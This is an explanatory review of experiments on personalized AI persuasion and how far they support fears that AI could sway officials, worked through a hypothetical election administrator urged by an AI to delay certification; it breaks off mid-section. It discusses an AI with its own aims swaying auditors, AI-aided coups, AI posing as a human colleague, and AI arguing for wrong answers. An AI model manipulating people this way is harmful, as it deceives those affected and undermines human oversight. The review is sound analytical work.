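# Personalized AI persuasion in dialogue and how far it reaches informed officials

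## What the experiments measure and what is claimed about officials

Personalized AI persuasion means using a conversational AI system to change what a particular person believes or does, with arguments tailored to facts about that person. These systems are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can hold a written conversation on almost any subject. In randomized trials over the past few years, tens of thousands of ordinary adults have discussed politics with such a model for about ten minutes, and on average their opinions changed noticeably.

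Some writers on AI fear that the same sort of conversation could persuade officials, meaning people with public authority whose decisions have legal or practical force, such as legislators, judges, military officers and election administrators. A handful of officials sometimes decide who holds power, so changing one official's mind could matter far more than shifting a survey result by a few points. How much the trials support that fear depends on what they measure.

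### The standard trial

Most of the experiments follow the pattern that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a company with an online pool of people who take surveys and experiments for pay. Each participant passed a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI, and answered some questions about themselves. Software then assigned them a random political issue, such as housing costs or public sector pay, from a list that totalled 707 across the trials. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on that issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box.

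Most participants were then randomly assigned to a conversation with a language model instructed to persuade them of a stance fixed in advance. Others were assigned to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. The model responded to what the participant had just typed, so this was a multi-turn dialogue rather than a single fixed message such as a leaflet. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, over about nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, they rated the same three statements again.

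Everyone answers twice, and some people change their answers for reasons unconnected with any argument. Writing out a justification makes some of them think again, and others simply give a different number the second time. Subtracting the first answer from the second would include these changes along with any effect of the conversation. Random assignment puts roughly the same mix of such people in both groups, so a gap between the groups at the end reflects the conversation.

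In symbols, let Y(1) be the rating a person would give after the dialogue and Y(0) the rating the same person would give without it. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everybody in the trial. Nobody can observe both ratings for one person, so researchers estimate it from the two groups:

average treatment effect ≈ mean final rating in the dialogue group − mean final rating in the control group

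If the dialogue group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the estimate is 9 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for each person's first rating, which removes much of the variation in people's initial views and narrows the margin of error. Between 2 and 4 percent of their participants dropped out after assignment, which can bias the comparison if one group loses more people than the other. They reran the analysis assuming the dropouts' ratings had not changed, and the main results held.

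The persuader can adjust the model's prompt and its post-training. A prompt is the written instruction given to the model. These trials used eight, assigned at random; one instructed the model only to be as persuasive as possible, another to use facts and evidence, and another to tell stories. Post-training is further training of a finished model, in this case to make it more persuasive. In the version that worked best, the researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would move a person most. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as the effect of a much larger commercial model.

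Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. On a 100-point scale, the bare prompt moved opinion by 8.34 points and the prompt asking for facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. It is correct to call the second effect either a little over 2 points larger or 27 percent larger, though the percentage sounds much more alarming.

The meaning of a point also depends on the outcome being measured. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report an effect of 19.7 points on signing a petition, which means that about 20 more people in every hundred signed. On an agreement scale, a 10-point effect is a change in the average rating and does not mean that 10 people in a hundred changed sides.

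An average also does not show who moved. The average effect would be 10 points if everyone moved by 10, or if one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and the other nine did not move. The difference may not matter much to a campaign that talks to a million voters, but it matters a great deal for a claim about one official, and a trial of this kind cannot show which happened. Researchers can at least report averages for subgroups. In the 2025 trials, the average was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed.

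### The claim, and who takes it seriously

The claim at issue is that an AI system could use conversation and knowledge of an individual official to change that official's beliefs enough to alter a decision about who holds power. Few people state the claim this precisely, and most who take it seriously argue for a broader one that would imply a danger to officials.

The best-known statement comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote on social media in October 2023 that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", with possibly strange results. University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Fox News noted at the time that he had not explained what the strange results might be. By October 2025, when Conversations with Tyler interviewed him for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*,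 he was more worried about AI that persuades people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

The 2023 remark has held up as a forecast about typed conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that leading models shifted opinions more than championship debaters and professional canvassers did. They also come closer than most experimenters to the claim about officials, describing choices about governance and legislation as contests of persuasion and warning that an AI with its own aims might sway the people who audit it. But their participants were members of the public on a survey panel.

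Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, give reasons why a machine might persuade better than a person. It can draft many replies and use the best, which is close to what the second model did in the trials described above. It does not tire, has no reputation to protect, and can return to the same person as often as is useful, at little cost. They also note that a machine lacks a body and first-hand experience, and that many people distrust new technology. They worry most about society at large, where human beliefs may come to depend on the few people who run the machines, or on whatever the machines have an incentive to promote, if machines hold most of the persuasive power.

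One of their examples does involve a technically informed insider. Google asked Blake Lemoine, an engineer, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking with the model, he became convinced that it was sentient. His supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and he then went public with it. But this is a single case with no control group. Nobody had set the model up to persuade him, and nobody knows what he would have come to believe without it.

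*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, connects persuasion more directly with political power. It lists persuasion among the abilities that could help a small group seize a state, along with weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. But persuasion is a minor part of the argument, which is mainly that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and that a leader with sufficiently advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. That leader would have no need to persuade officials, so the claim about officials matters most while people still hold those posts. Forethought treats human reluctance to follow illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, but how well that reluctance would withstand a very good argument is an open question.

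### The sceptics

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris, has the most general theory among the sceptics. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier (2020) argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers, because people have what he calls open vigilance. He reasons from evolution that communication lasts only if listeners gain from it on the whole, which requires them to tell good information from bad. People therefore weigh a message against what they already believe and consider who is vouching for it. They are open to a good argument, but when they cannot check a claim and have no reason to trust its source, they mostly keep their existing view.

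In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that predates the large dialogue trials, Mercier said he was not worried about AI persuasion, though he added that he knew little about language models. He argued that the internet already holds more articles than anyone will read, so more or better ones change little. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, then described an AI that gathers everything a person has written and composes the argument most likely to convince that person. Mercier conceded that a brilliant philosopher who could talk to each of his readers would persuade far more of them than his book does, and said that if AI adds anything to existing persuasion, it will be by tailoring arguments to each person. But he doubted that anyone could do this at scale, because people do not have the time.

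In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) apply similar reasoning to elections, with more evidence. They cite a field experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues in which some 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments by Kalla and Broockman, which put the average effect of campaign contact on general election choices at zero. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with a language model can change opinions, but they object that researchers paid the participants to have those conversations, and that reaching voters this way currently costs more than ordinary campaign methods.

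The argument from attention and cost is much weaker for officials. It concerns audiences of millions, but somebody who wants one decision needs the attention of only one person. A price per conversation that would ruin a campaign is trivial when there is a single conversation. Another part of the sceptical case is stronger for officials. *Don't Panic (Yet)* also argues that persuasion tends to fail when it runs against people's incentives, preferences or values, and an official whose career depends on a decision has stronger incentives than a survey participant with a view on housing policy. Officials also differ from survey participants in what they know and whom they can consult.

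### An election administrator, and five links

Suppose a woman runs the elections in a county of an imaginary state. Her staff have counted the votes and checked the totals against the number of ballots issued. State law gives her a fixed number of days to certify the result by signing a declaration that the count is complete and correct. The law gives her no discretion, and if a candidate disputes the count, a court decides. The election is close, and her county's votes will settle it. During those days, an AI system urges her to delay certification.

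Delaying her signature would have serious consequences for the administrator, even though she would not have to alter a figure or name the wrong winner. She would miss a legal deadline, and a judge could order her to sign. She could lose her post and face prosecution, and her colleagues would know what she had done. Every later step that needs her certificate would stall, and the losing side would gain time and a reason to call the result doubtful. Signing can also put her at risk. She may be receiving threats, and Simon and Altay list the intimidation of election officials among the threats to democracy that they consider more pressing than AI. She is at least in a strong position on the evidence, because her own office produced it.

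For the AI to bring about the delay, five things have to happen:

1. Reach: the AI's messages get to her.
2. Engagement: she reads them and replies, for long enough that an argument can develop.
3. Shift: her belief about whether to certify moves far enough to bear on the decision.
4. Persistence: the change lasts until the moment she has to sign or refuse.
5. Action: she withholds her signature in spite of the cost.

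The chance that every step in the chain succeeds is the chance of reaching the official, times the chance that the official engages once reached, and so on through to action. Any numerical estimate of the case is based on this product. A high chance at one step cannot make up for a near-zero chance at another, so even the most persuasive AI would achieve nothing with an administrator who deletes its message.

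The usual trial measures effects on people who have already engaged with an AI and doesn't test whether the AI could reach or engage them elsewhere. Participants have signed up to a panel and are paid for their time, about £12 an hour in the 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers. That study also excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. People in the 2025 trials stayed well past the two exchanges required for their fee, which is some evidence of willing engagement, but they had already sat down to do a paid task. Hackenburg and colleagues say it remains unclear whether people would keep up demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. In the 2026 study, they add that logins and identity checks guard many of the channels an AI would have to use to approach people.

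The trials measure shifts in belief well, but they cannot show how large a shift would change an official's decision. An administrator who starts out almost certain that she must certify could move by the average amount and still be firmly against delay. For the first set of issues in the 2025 trials, the researchers deliberately chose stances with moderate public support, so that ratings had room to move in either direction. The administrator's question, by contrast, concerns her legal duty and facts she has checked. A rating also differs somewhat from a disposition to act. Burtell and Woodside use a distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his co-authors, who defined an opinion as a person's usual answer to a specific question and an attitude as an inclination to approach or avoid something. Burtell and Woodside expect the more dangerous effects of persuasion to come through attitudes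 in this sense. A 0 to 100 agreement scale comes closer to recording opinions, even though the trial researchers call the result an attitude.

Researchers can measure whether an effect lasts only by contacting participants again. In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 comparison, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later. The official's deadline is days away, so slow fading would protect her less than it would protect a voter who talks to a chatbot in spring and votes in autumn. What she hears from a lawyer or a deputy in those days could matter more than the passage of time, but participants in the standard trial get no such input before their second rating.

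The trials usually don't measure action, because they end with that second rating. In the petition experiments, however, participants could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address. Conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Hackenburg and colleagues call such actions relatively low-cost, which is fair, since signers only had to agree to some emails from a campaign group, while the administrator would risk losing her post and being prosecuted.

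Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, how much a version changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it produced (the correlation was 0.05). Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An official who is already inclined to act might therefore need only a push, with no change of belief. The shift in belief may hardly be necessary for an administrator who privately suspects that something went wrong with the count, but all five links in the chain have to hold for one who is sure of her figures.

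## How to read a debate trial between AI and human persuaders

The UK trials compared people who had talked to an AI with people who had not. In other researchers' trials, every participant has a conversation with either an AI or a person. These trials measure whether the AI is more persuasive than a human, not how much it changes people's minds. An AI could be more persuasive than a human even if both have little effect. A less persuasive AI could still be worth using because it costs so little.

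### Ten minutes against GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind. In it, 900 people in the United States debated online with either another participant or GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Participants first filled in a short form about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Software then assigned them a proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue, regardless of their own views. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a written debate of about ten minutes. The debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, each limited to three or four minutes.

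Salvi and colleagues showed some opponents, both human and GPT-4, the participant's answers to the form so that they could adapt their arguments to these personal details. They also sorted the propositions into three groups by how strong people's opinions on them tended to be. Combining the two kinds of opponent, the presence or absence of personal details, and the three groups of topics gives twelve conditions.

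The reference point was debates against a human who did not have the participant's personal details. When the opponent was GPT-4 with those details, the odds that a participant ended up in closer agreement with the opponent were 81.2 percent higher than the reference (95 percent confidence interval, 26.0 to 160.7 percent). For GPT-4 without the details, the odds were about a fifth higher, a difference that could be chance. Human opponents did no better with the details. Their odds were slightly below the reference, which could also be chance.

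The famous result comes from only one of the two GPT-4 arms, the one in which GPT-4 had personal details. GPT-4 clearly beat people only in that arm, but measuring the effect of the details requires comparing it with the arm in which GPT-4 lacked them. The odds in the two arms differ by a factor of about 1.5, and the intervals are so wide that the true factor could be much larger or close to 1. Larger tests of personalization are a better guide to what personal data add.

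### What an 81 percent increase in odds means

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An even chance has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2 percent gives 1.812, and turning that back into a probability gives

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

or about 64 percent. An even chance has therefore gone up by 14 percentage points. The ends of the confidence interval convert in the same way, to about 56 and 72 percent, so the trial is compatible with a slight edge over human opponents and with a large one.

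The change in probability depends on the starting point. A chance of 20 percent becomes 31 percent and a chance of 90 percent becomes 94 percent. If the election administrator had a 1 percent chance of refusing to certify after hearing from a human, the same multiplier would raise it to 1.8 percent. There is no good reason to expect a multiplier from debates on topics like school uniforms to apply to her legal duty, but the arithmetic shows that a large increase in odds can barely change the probability when someone is nearly certain.

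Salvi and colleagues also report that in pairs where the AI and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the details was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. This figure comes from the same conversion from odds, which is exact only if the outcome has two possible values. On a scale with very many steps, an odds ratio of 1.81 would mean that the person who faced the AI ended up higher in about 60 percent of pairs. On a five-point scale, the figure should be between 60 and 64.4 percent.

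The figure also says little about how far people moved. Ratings from 1 to 5 have an order, but nothing guarantees that the distance from 2 to 3 is the same as from 4 to 5. Statisticians often deal with this by modelling the odds of a rating at or above each step. Take some invented participants who all start at 2, and suppose that most of them stay there after debating a human. If the AI multiplies the odds by 1.812 at every step, their ratings change like this:

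| Final rating | After a human opponent | After GPT-4 with personal details |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 85% | 91% |
| 3 or higher | 25% | 38% |
| 4 or higher | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 2% | 4% |
| Average rating | 2.22 | 2.49 |

The AI's advantage in this example is about a quarter of one step, and most people still disagree with the proposition at the end. A different starting distribution would give a different advantage, so the odds ratio can't be converted into an amount of belief without the underlying ratings. The odds ratio does not mean that belief changed by 81 points or that the AI changed the minds of 81 percent of people.

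The trial also lacks the control group that the UK trials had, because every condition included a debate. It therefore can't separate the effect of a human opponent from the changes people make when they answer the same question twice. Participants in all twelve conditions also wrote arguments for an assigned side, which may itself shift opinions. The comparison between opponents is still fair, but the trial can't show how much persuasion took place in total.

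### A quiz with money at stake

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in an online quiz with 1,242 participants in the United States. Unlike in an opinion debate, the questions had right answers, and quiz takers could earn more by answering correctly. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding, which addresses the complaint that people in such experiments don't try very hard.

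The researchers measured compliance, the share of answers that matched what the persuader was arguing for. Overall, compliance was about 68 percent with Claude and 60 percent with human persuaders. The gap was larger when persuaders argued for wrong answers (about 46 percent with Claude and 35 percent with humans) than when they argued for right ones (about 89 and 85 percent).

Compliance overstates the effect of both persuaders because it includes people who would have picked the answer the persuader argued for anyway. Accuracy is the better measure here because the researchers could compare it with the accuracy of people who took the quiz alone. Claude raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders moved it by about 8 points in each direction. Quiz takers' earnings rose and fell with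 their accuracy, so people earned less when the AI argued for wrong answers.

The quiz is closer to the administrator's situation than a debate about uniforms is, because she too faces a question with a correct answer and loses something by getting it wrong. But the quiz takers had a few minutes and a small bonus at stake, and they often had no idea of the answer, so for many of them the persuader was the only source of evidence. The administrator would have her own count to check a false claim against.

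Claude's advantage also shrank over successive questions, while the human persuaders held steady. Quiz takers may have learned that a fluent, confident explanation was no sign of a correct answer, or they may have grown tired of reading long messages. The experiment doesn't show which. Either way, the decline is some evidence against the idea that an AI becomes more dangerous simply because it can keep talking to the same person. But the whole quiz took place in a single session and each question was a new topic, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that spends weeks on one argument with one official.

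### Why the average difference can be close to zero

Both of these trials favour the AI, but *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. It pooled 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. The studies used different scales, so it converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The pooled g was 0.02 in favour of AI (p = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would score above a randomly chosen person from the human group about 50.6 percent of the time.

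A common conversion puts GPT-4 with personal details at a g of about 0.33 against the human reference, far from the pooled average of 0.02. Both figures can be correct, because a pooled average is a poor guide to any single trial when results vary between trials. If half of all trials favoured AI by 0.3 and the other half favoured humans by 0.3, the average would be zero even though no trial had found a tie.

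Hölbling and colleagues report that about 76 percent of the variation between the estimates went beyond what chance would produce, which suggests that the true effects differ between trials. That percentage tends to rise with the size of the studies, so it does not directly measure how far apart the true effects are, but it is high enough that the average is a poor forecast for a new trial. They tested possible reasons one at a time, including the AI model, the subject and whether the AI conversed or sent a single message, and none was statistically significant. Together the factors accounted for about 82 percent of the variation. With only 12 estimates, a statistical model with several factors can fit the data well by luck, so this result is at most a hint about which factors to investigate.

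A closer reading of the debate trial resolves some of its conflict with the meta-analysis. Without personal details, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human, much as the pooled result of 0.02 would suggest. The meta-analysis also covers an earlier generation of models and includes single messages as well as dialogue. Its result is better evidence that "AI against humans" is too broad a comparison to have one answer. Citing it as evidence that today's models are only as persuasive as people in conversation would be a mistake.

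### Who the human rival was

A win over human persuaders means more if the humans were skilled. In the GPT-4 debates, they were other members of the survey panel, who were assigned a side and had a few minutes to type. A person typing 40 words a minute can write about 160 words in a four-minute opening, minus the time spent thinking, while GPT-4 can write several paragraphs in seconds. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the time limit. That part would disappear against a lobbyist, who can spend a week on a letter to an official.

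The human persuaders in the quiz were better motivated, but they were still ordinary participants. AI won the 2026 comparison with championship debaters and professional canvassers, the strongest human baseline so far, so it is hard to argue that AI only beats amateurs. The pooled average from earlier studies should count for less now that newer models have beaten skilled people directly.

But the skilled canvassers and debaters also had to persuade by text. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face and can notice when someone is getting impatient, and debaters normally speak to a room. Typing keeps them from using much of their skill but barely limits a language model. The result is a fair guide to persuasion by email and chat, but it doesn't show that an AI would beat the same canvasser in person.

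None of the human persuaders had an existing relationship with the person they were trying to persuade, which is probably the advantage that counts most with an official. The administrator's deputy has worked with her through earlier elections and will face the consequences of bad advice. The county's lawyer has professional duties and can tell her what a judge is likely to do. An AI's success against strangers in a debate does not show that it can be more persuasive than the deputy or the lawyer.

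### The topic and the strength of prior opinions

Participants in the GPT-4 debates were randomly assigned both a topic and a side. This is good practice, because people might otherwise choose topics on which they were already wavering, but it also means that many participants spent ten minutes on something they had never cared about. For someone with a weak opinion about uniforms, moving from 2 to 3 on the agreement scale is a very small concession.

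Psychologists who study attitude strength find that people hold an opinion more firmly when they are certain of it, when it matters to them personally, and when it rests on direct experience. All three apply to an administrator who has just overseen a count. The debate trial's three topic groups capture this only partly, because a participant can be indifferent to a topic on which most people have strong views. The grouping also splits the sample into conditions averaging 75 people, which is too few to say with any confidence how the AI's advantage changes as opinions get stronger.

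A trial would be more informative about officials if it recruited people who already had a stake in the question, recorded how certain they were beforehand, and reported results separately for the most certain. When a trial gives only an average across assigned topics, much of the change in opinion probably came from people with little reason to resist.

### Whether participants knew it was an AI

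People may respond differently to an argument if they think a machine wrote it. Some will discount it, and others may concede more easily because losing an argument to a program doesn't hurt their pride. Participants may also guess that the researchers hope to show how persuasive AI is, and adjust their answers to help. Random assignment can't remove these reactions when they occur only in the AI group.

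In the debate trial, about three quarters of those who faced GPT-4 correctly said afterwards that it was an AI, while people who faced a human did no better than chance. Participants who believed they had debated an AI also tended to agree with their opponent more. The reason is unclear because they gave their guess after the debate. Perhaps thinking that the opponent was an AI made them more receptive, or perhaps hearing an unusually good argument led them to conclude that it came from an AI. Comparing participants by their guesses can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to choose at random which participants are told that their opponent is an AI and which are told that it is a person.

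How often people can tell an AI from a person depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes and then said which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, judges picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked GPT-4o, also without a persona, 21 percent of the time, about the same as ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made people better judges.

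Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got nearly the opposite result. They set no time limit, and 36 of 37 judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, after about 14 minutes on average. They suggest that short time limits may explain why AI did so well elsewhere, but their own data don't support this well, since conversation length did not predict whether a judge was right. They also describe a follow-up to the five-minute experiment, with 15-minute games and GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, in which judges correctly identified the persona version in only 41 percent of games. The choice of model and the instructions seem to be a better explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences, which is unusual for a student in a chat.

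Most people recognized GPT-4 in one debate trial, but officials might not recognize a newer model trying to pass as a person. The judges in these tests knew that one of the two was a machine, while an official reading a message from an apparent constituent has no such warning. AI can also persuade people without concealment. Participants in the UK trials knew they might be talking to an AI, and their opinions still changed.

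Concealment would matter more for reaching the administrator and keeping her in the conversation. She might delete a message from an unknown chatbot but answer one that seemed to come from an official in the next county. The AI would then benefit from her existing relationship with that colleague, an advantage GPT-4 did not have in its debates with strangers. But she could easily check who sent the message by calling the colleague on a number she already has.

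## How to read the trials that reduced belief in conspiracies

The best-known trial on conspiracy theories tested beliefs that people already held, whereas the debate trials assigned people a topic. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they found convincing, then had GPT-4 Turbo try to talk them out of it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average. Many psychologists had thought it nearly impossible to talk people out of such beliefs, because they believed people hold them to meet a need for control or certainty.

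### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Each participant described the theory in their own words, then the evidence or experiences that had led them to it. The model condensed the description into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded people who had not described a real conspiracy theory, who rated theirs below 50, or who said the summary was inaccurate. The published analysis covered 2,190 believers in two studies.

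Software then randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of conversation. In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo received the person's theory, reasons and rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. Those reasons also served as the opening message, so the model's first reply responded to them. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same sentence again. The control group also had three rounds with the model, but about the American medical system, cats and dogs, or firefighters. Both groups knew they were talking to an AI, so comparing them controls for any effect of chatting with an AI in itself.

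In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95 percent confidence interval, 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The often-quoted 20 percent reduction is relative to participants' initial belief. Treated participants lost 21 percent of their initial belief in the first study and 19 percent in the second, while the control groups lost 1 and 3 percent. Someone who starts at 80 and loses a fifth of that ends at 64, still above the scale's midpoint of 50. In the first study, 27 percent of the treatment group ended below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and most of the other treated participants still leaned towards their theory.

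The researchers contacted participants in the first study again after ten days and after two months. Average belief in the treatment group had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. Nearly a third of participants were missing at two months, but the share was almost the same in both groups. The difference between the groups was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that people who missed the follow-up had gone back to their old belief.

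A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims the model made in a sample of conversations about the main kinds of conspiracy theory, and found 127 true, one misleading and none false. The sample is small, but these ratings make it unlikely that the model succeeded by inventing evidence.

The model reduced belief more when the theory was less plausible. GPT-4 Turbo rated the plausibility of each theory in the second study. Belief in the least plausible theories, which about 30 percent of participants had named, fell by 16.3 points relative to the control group. Belief in theories one step below the most plausible fell by 5.5 points, which could be due to chance. Belief did not fall among the 1.2 percent of participants whose theory was true, such as those who named the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, though there were too few of them for a useful estimate. Because the same model rated the theories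 and argued against them, it may have argued less well against claims that its training data supported. An official's well-founded belief would be at the plausible end of this range.

### Errors in the published data

*Science*, which published the trial, has since attached a warning to it. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added faulty rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to that dataset, titled *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The primary analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the fall in belief of about 20 percent and the two-month result both remain. The point estimates given above come from the original analysis and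 may differ slightly from the corrected ones.

Other experiments are a better reason to trust the result than the original team's own reanalysis. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). A Dutch and German team, whose study is described below, also found a clear effect on belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Members of the original team have found the effect with other beliefs and another company's model. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,224 people who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and belief fell substantially compared with the control groups.

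### Tailoring without a profile

GPT-4 Turbo received only what each participant had just written about the theory, not their age, politics or browsing history. It still tailored its arguments to each participant, because that text included the argument it needed to answer.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts at debunking had failed because believers in the same theory can rely on quite different evidence. Suppose one person thinks the moon landings were faked because the shadows in the photographs fall in the wrong directions, and another thinks so because they read that radiation would have killed the astronauts. A leaflet about shadows wouldn't address the second person's reason. A single sentence from that person about radiation would help someone write a better leaflet, whereas knowing their age and education would not.

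Tailoring an argument to a person's stated reasons is different from personalizing it by profile, as in the debate trial where GPT-4 saw its opponent's age, education and politics. A persuader can use a profile to guess what might appeal to someone, but a stated reason shows what the belief depends on, or at least what the person thinks it depends on. A weak effect of demographic data in other trials is therefore not evidence that tailoring to stated reasons is weak.

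This means an AI could tailor its arguments to the election administrator without already having a file on her, but she would have to tell it why she trusts the count. If she never replies, it has nothing to respond to, so this kind of tailoring depends on the engagement link in the chain.

The 2024 trial can't show how much the tailoring contributed, because its control group discussed an unrelated subject. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating that effect in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited people with conspiratorial views about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Some discussed their theory with an AI, some read a fixed list of the known facts, and some chatted about an unrelated subject.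 Belief fell by about 7 points more after the dialogue than after the unrelated chat. It fell by 5.6 points more than after the fact list for the Trump theories, and by 6.5 points more for the Kirk theories.

The dialogue therefore had an effect that a list of facts did not. The dialogue also aimed to persuade and kept people on the subject longer than the list did, and either difference may explain part of its advantage. The effect was only about half as large as in the 2024 trial. Little was known about either gunman at the time, and in the Trump conversations the model used less evidence and more often advised people to wait for it. This shortage of facts may not explain the whole gap, because the samples also differed.

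Tailoring to a person's values as well as their evidence seems to make little difference. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the AI tailored information to the person's claim, and another tailored its arguments to their values. Both reduced belief more than a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. In *Just the facts*, a separate test of eight versions of the dialogue, most changes to the dialogue did not eliminate the effect.

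### Whether the speaker seems human

The debate trial left open whether people concede more easily to a machine, which has no obvious political side. Two later experiments on conspiracy theories tested this by randomly assigning what participants were told about the speaker.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants they would talk to an AI and others they would talk to an expert, but everyone talked to GPT-4o for two rounds. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and what participants had been told made no significant difference. Of those told they would talk to an expert, 45 percent later referred to the speaker in terms that clearly meant a human, while 21 percent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the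 result.

Participants who did not believe a conspiracy theory discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Their confidence in these beliefs fell by 5 points, half as much as for conspiracy theories. The 2024 result may therefore overstate how much the same method can change other beliefs, even poorly supported ones.

The independent team got a different result for how the chatbot was labelled. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot labelled either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and by 13.8 with the human one. The team had expected participants to see the AI as more neutral, but they saw the supposed human as more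 neutral.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of machines on health topics, or have grown warier of chatbots in general. But they also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were the hardest to persuade, removing them would make the human label look more effective than it was. The two experiments do not settle whether pretending to be human helps an AI persuade. In both, the effect did not depend on people thinking they were talking to a machine, so preferring human advice does not protect an official if the AI conceals what it is.

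### Raising belief

To get the administrator to delay certification, an AI would have to create doubt about a sound vote count. Trials in which an AI corrects false beliefs give little evidence of whether it could do this, because in those trials the facts support the AI's case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an AI could raise belief in conspiracies as well as lower it, in four experiments with 3,996 American adults.

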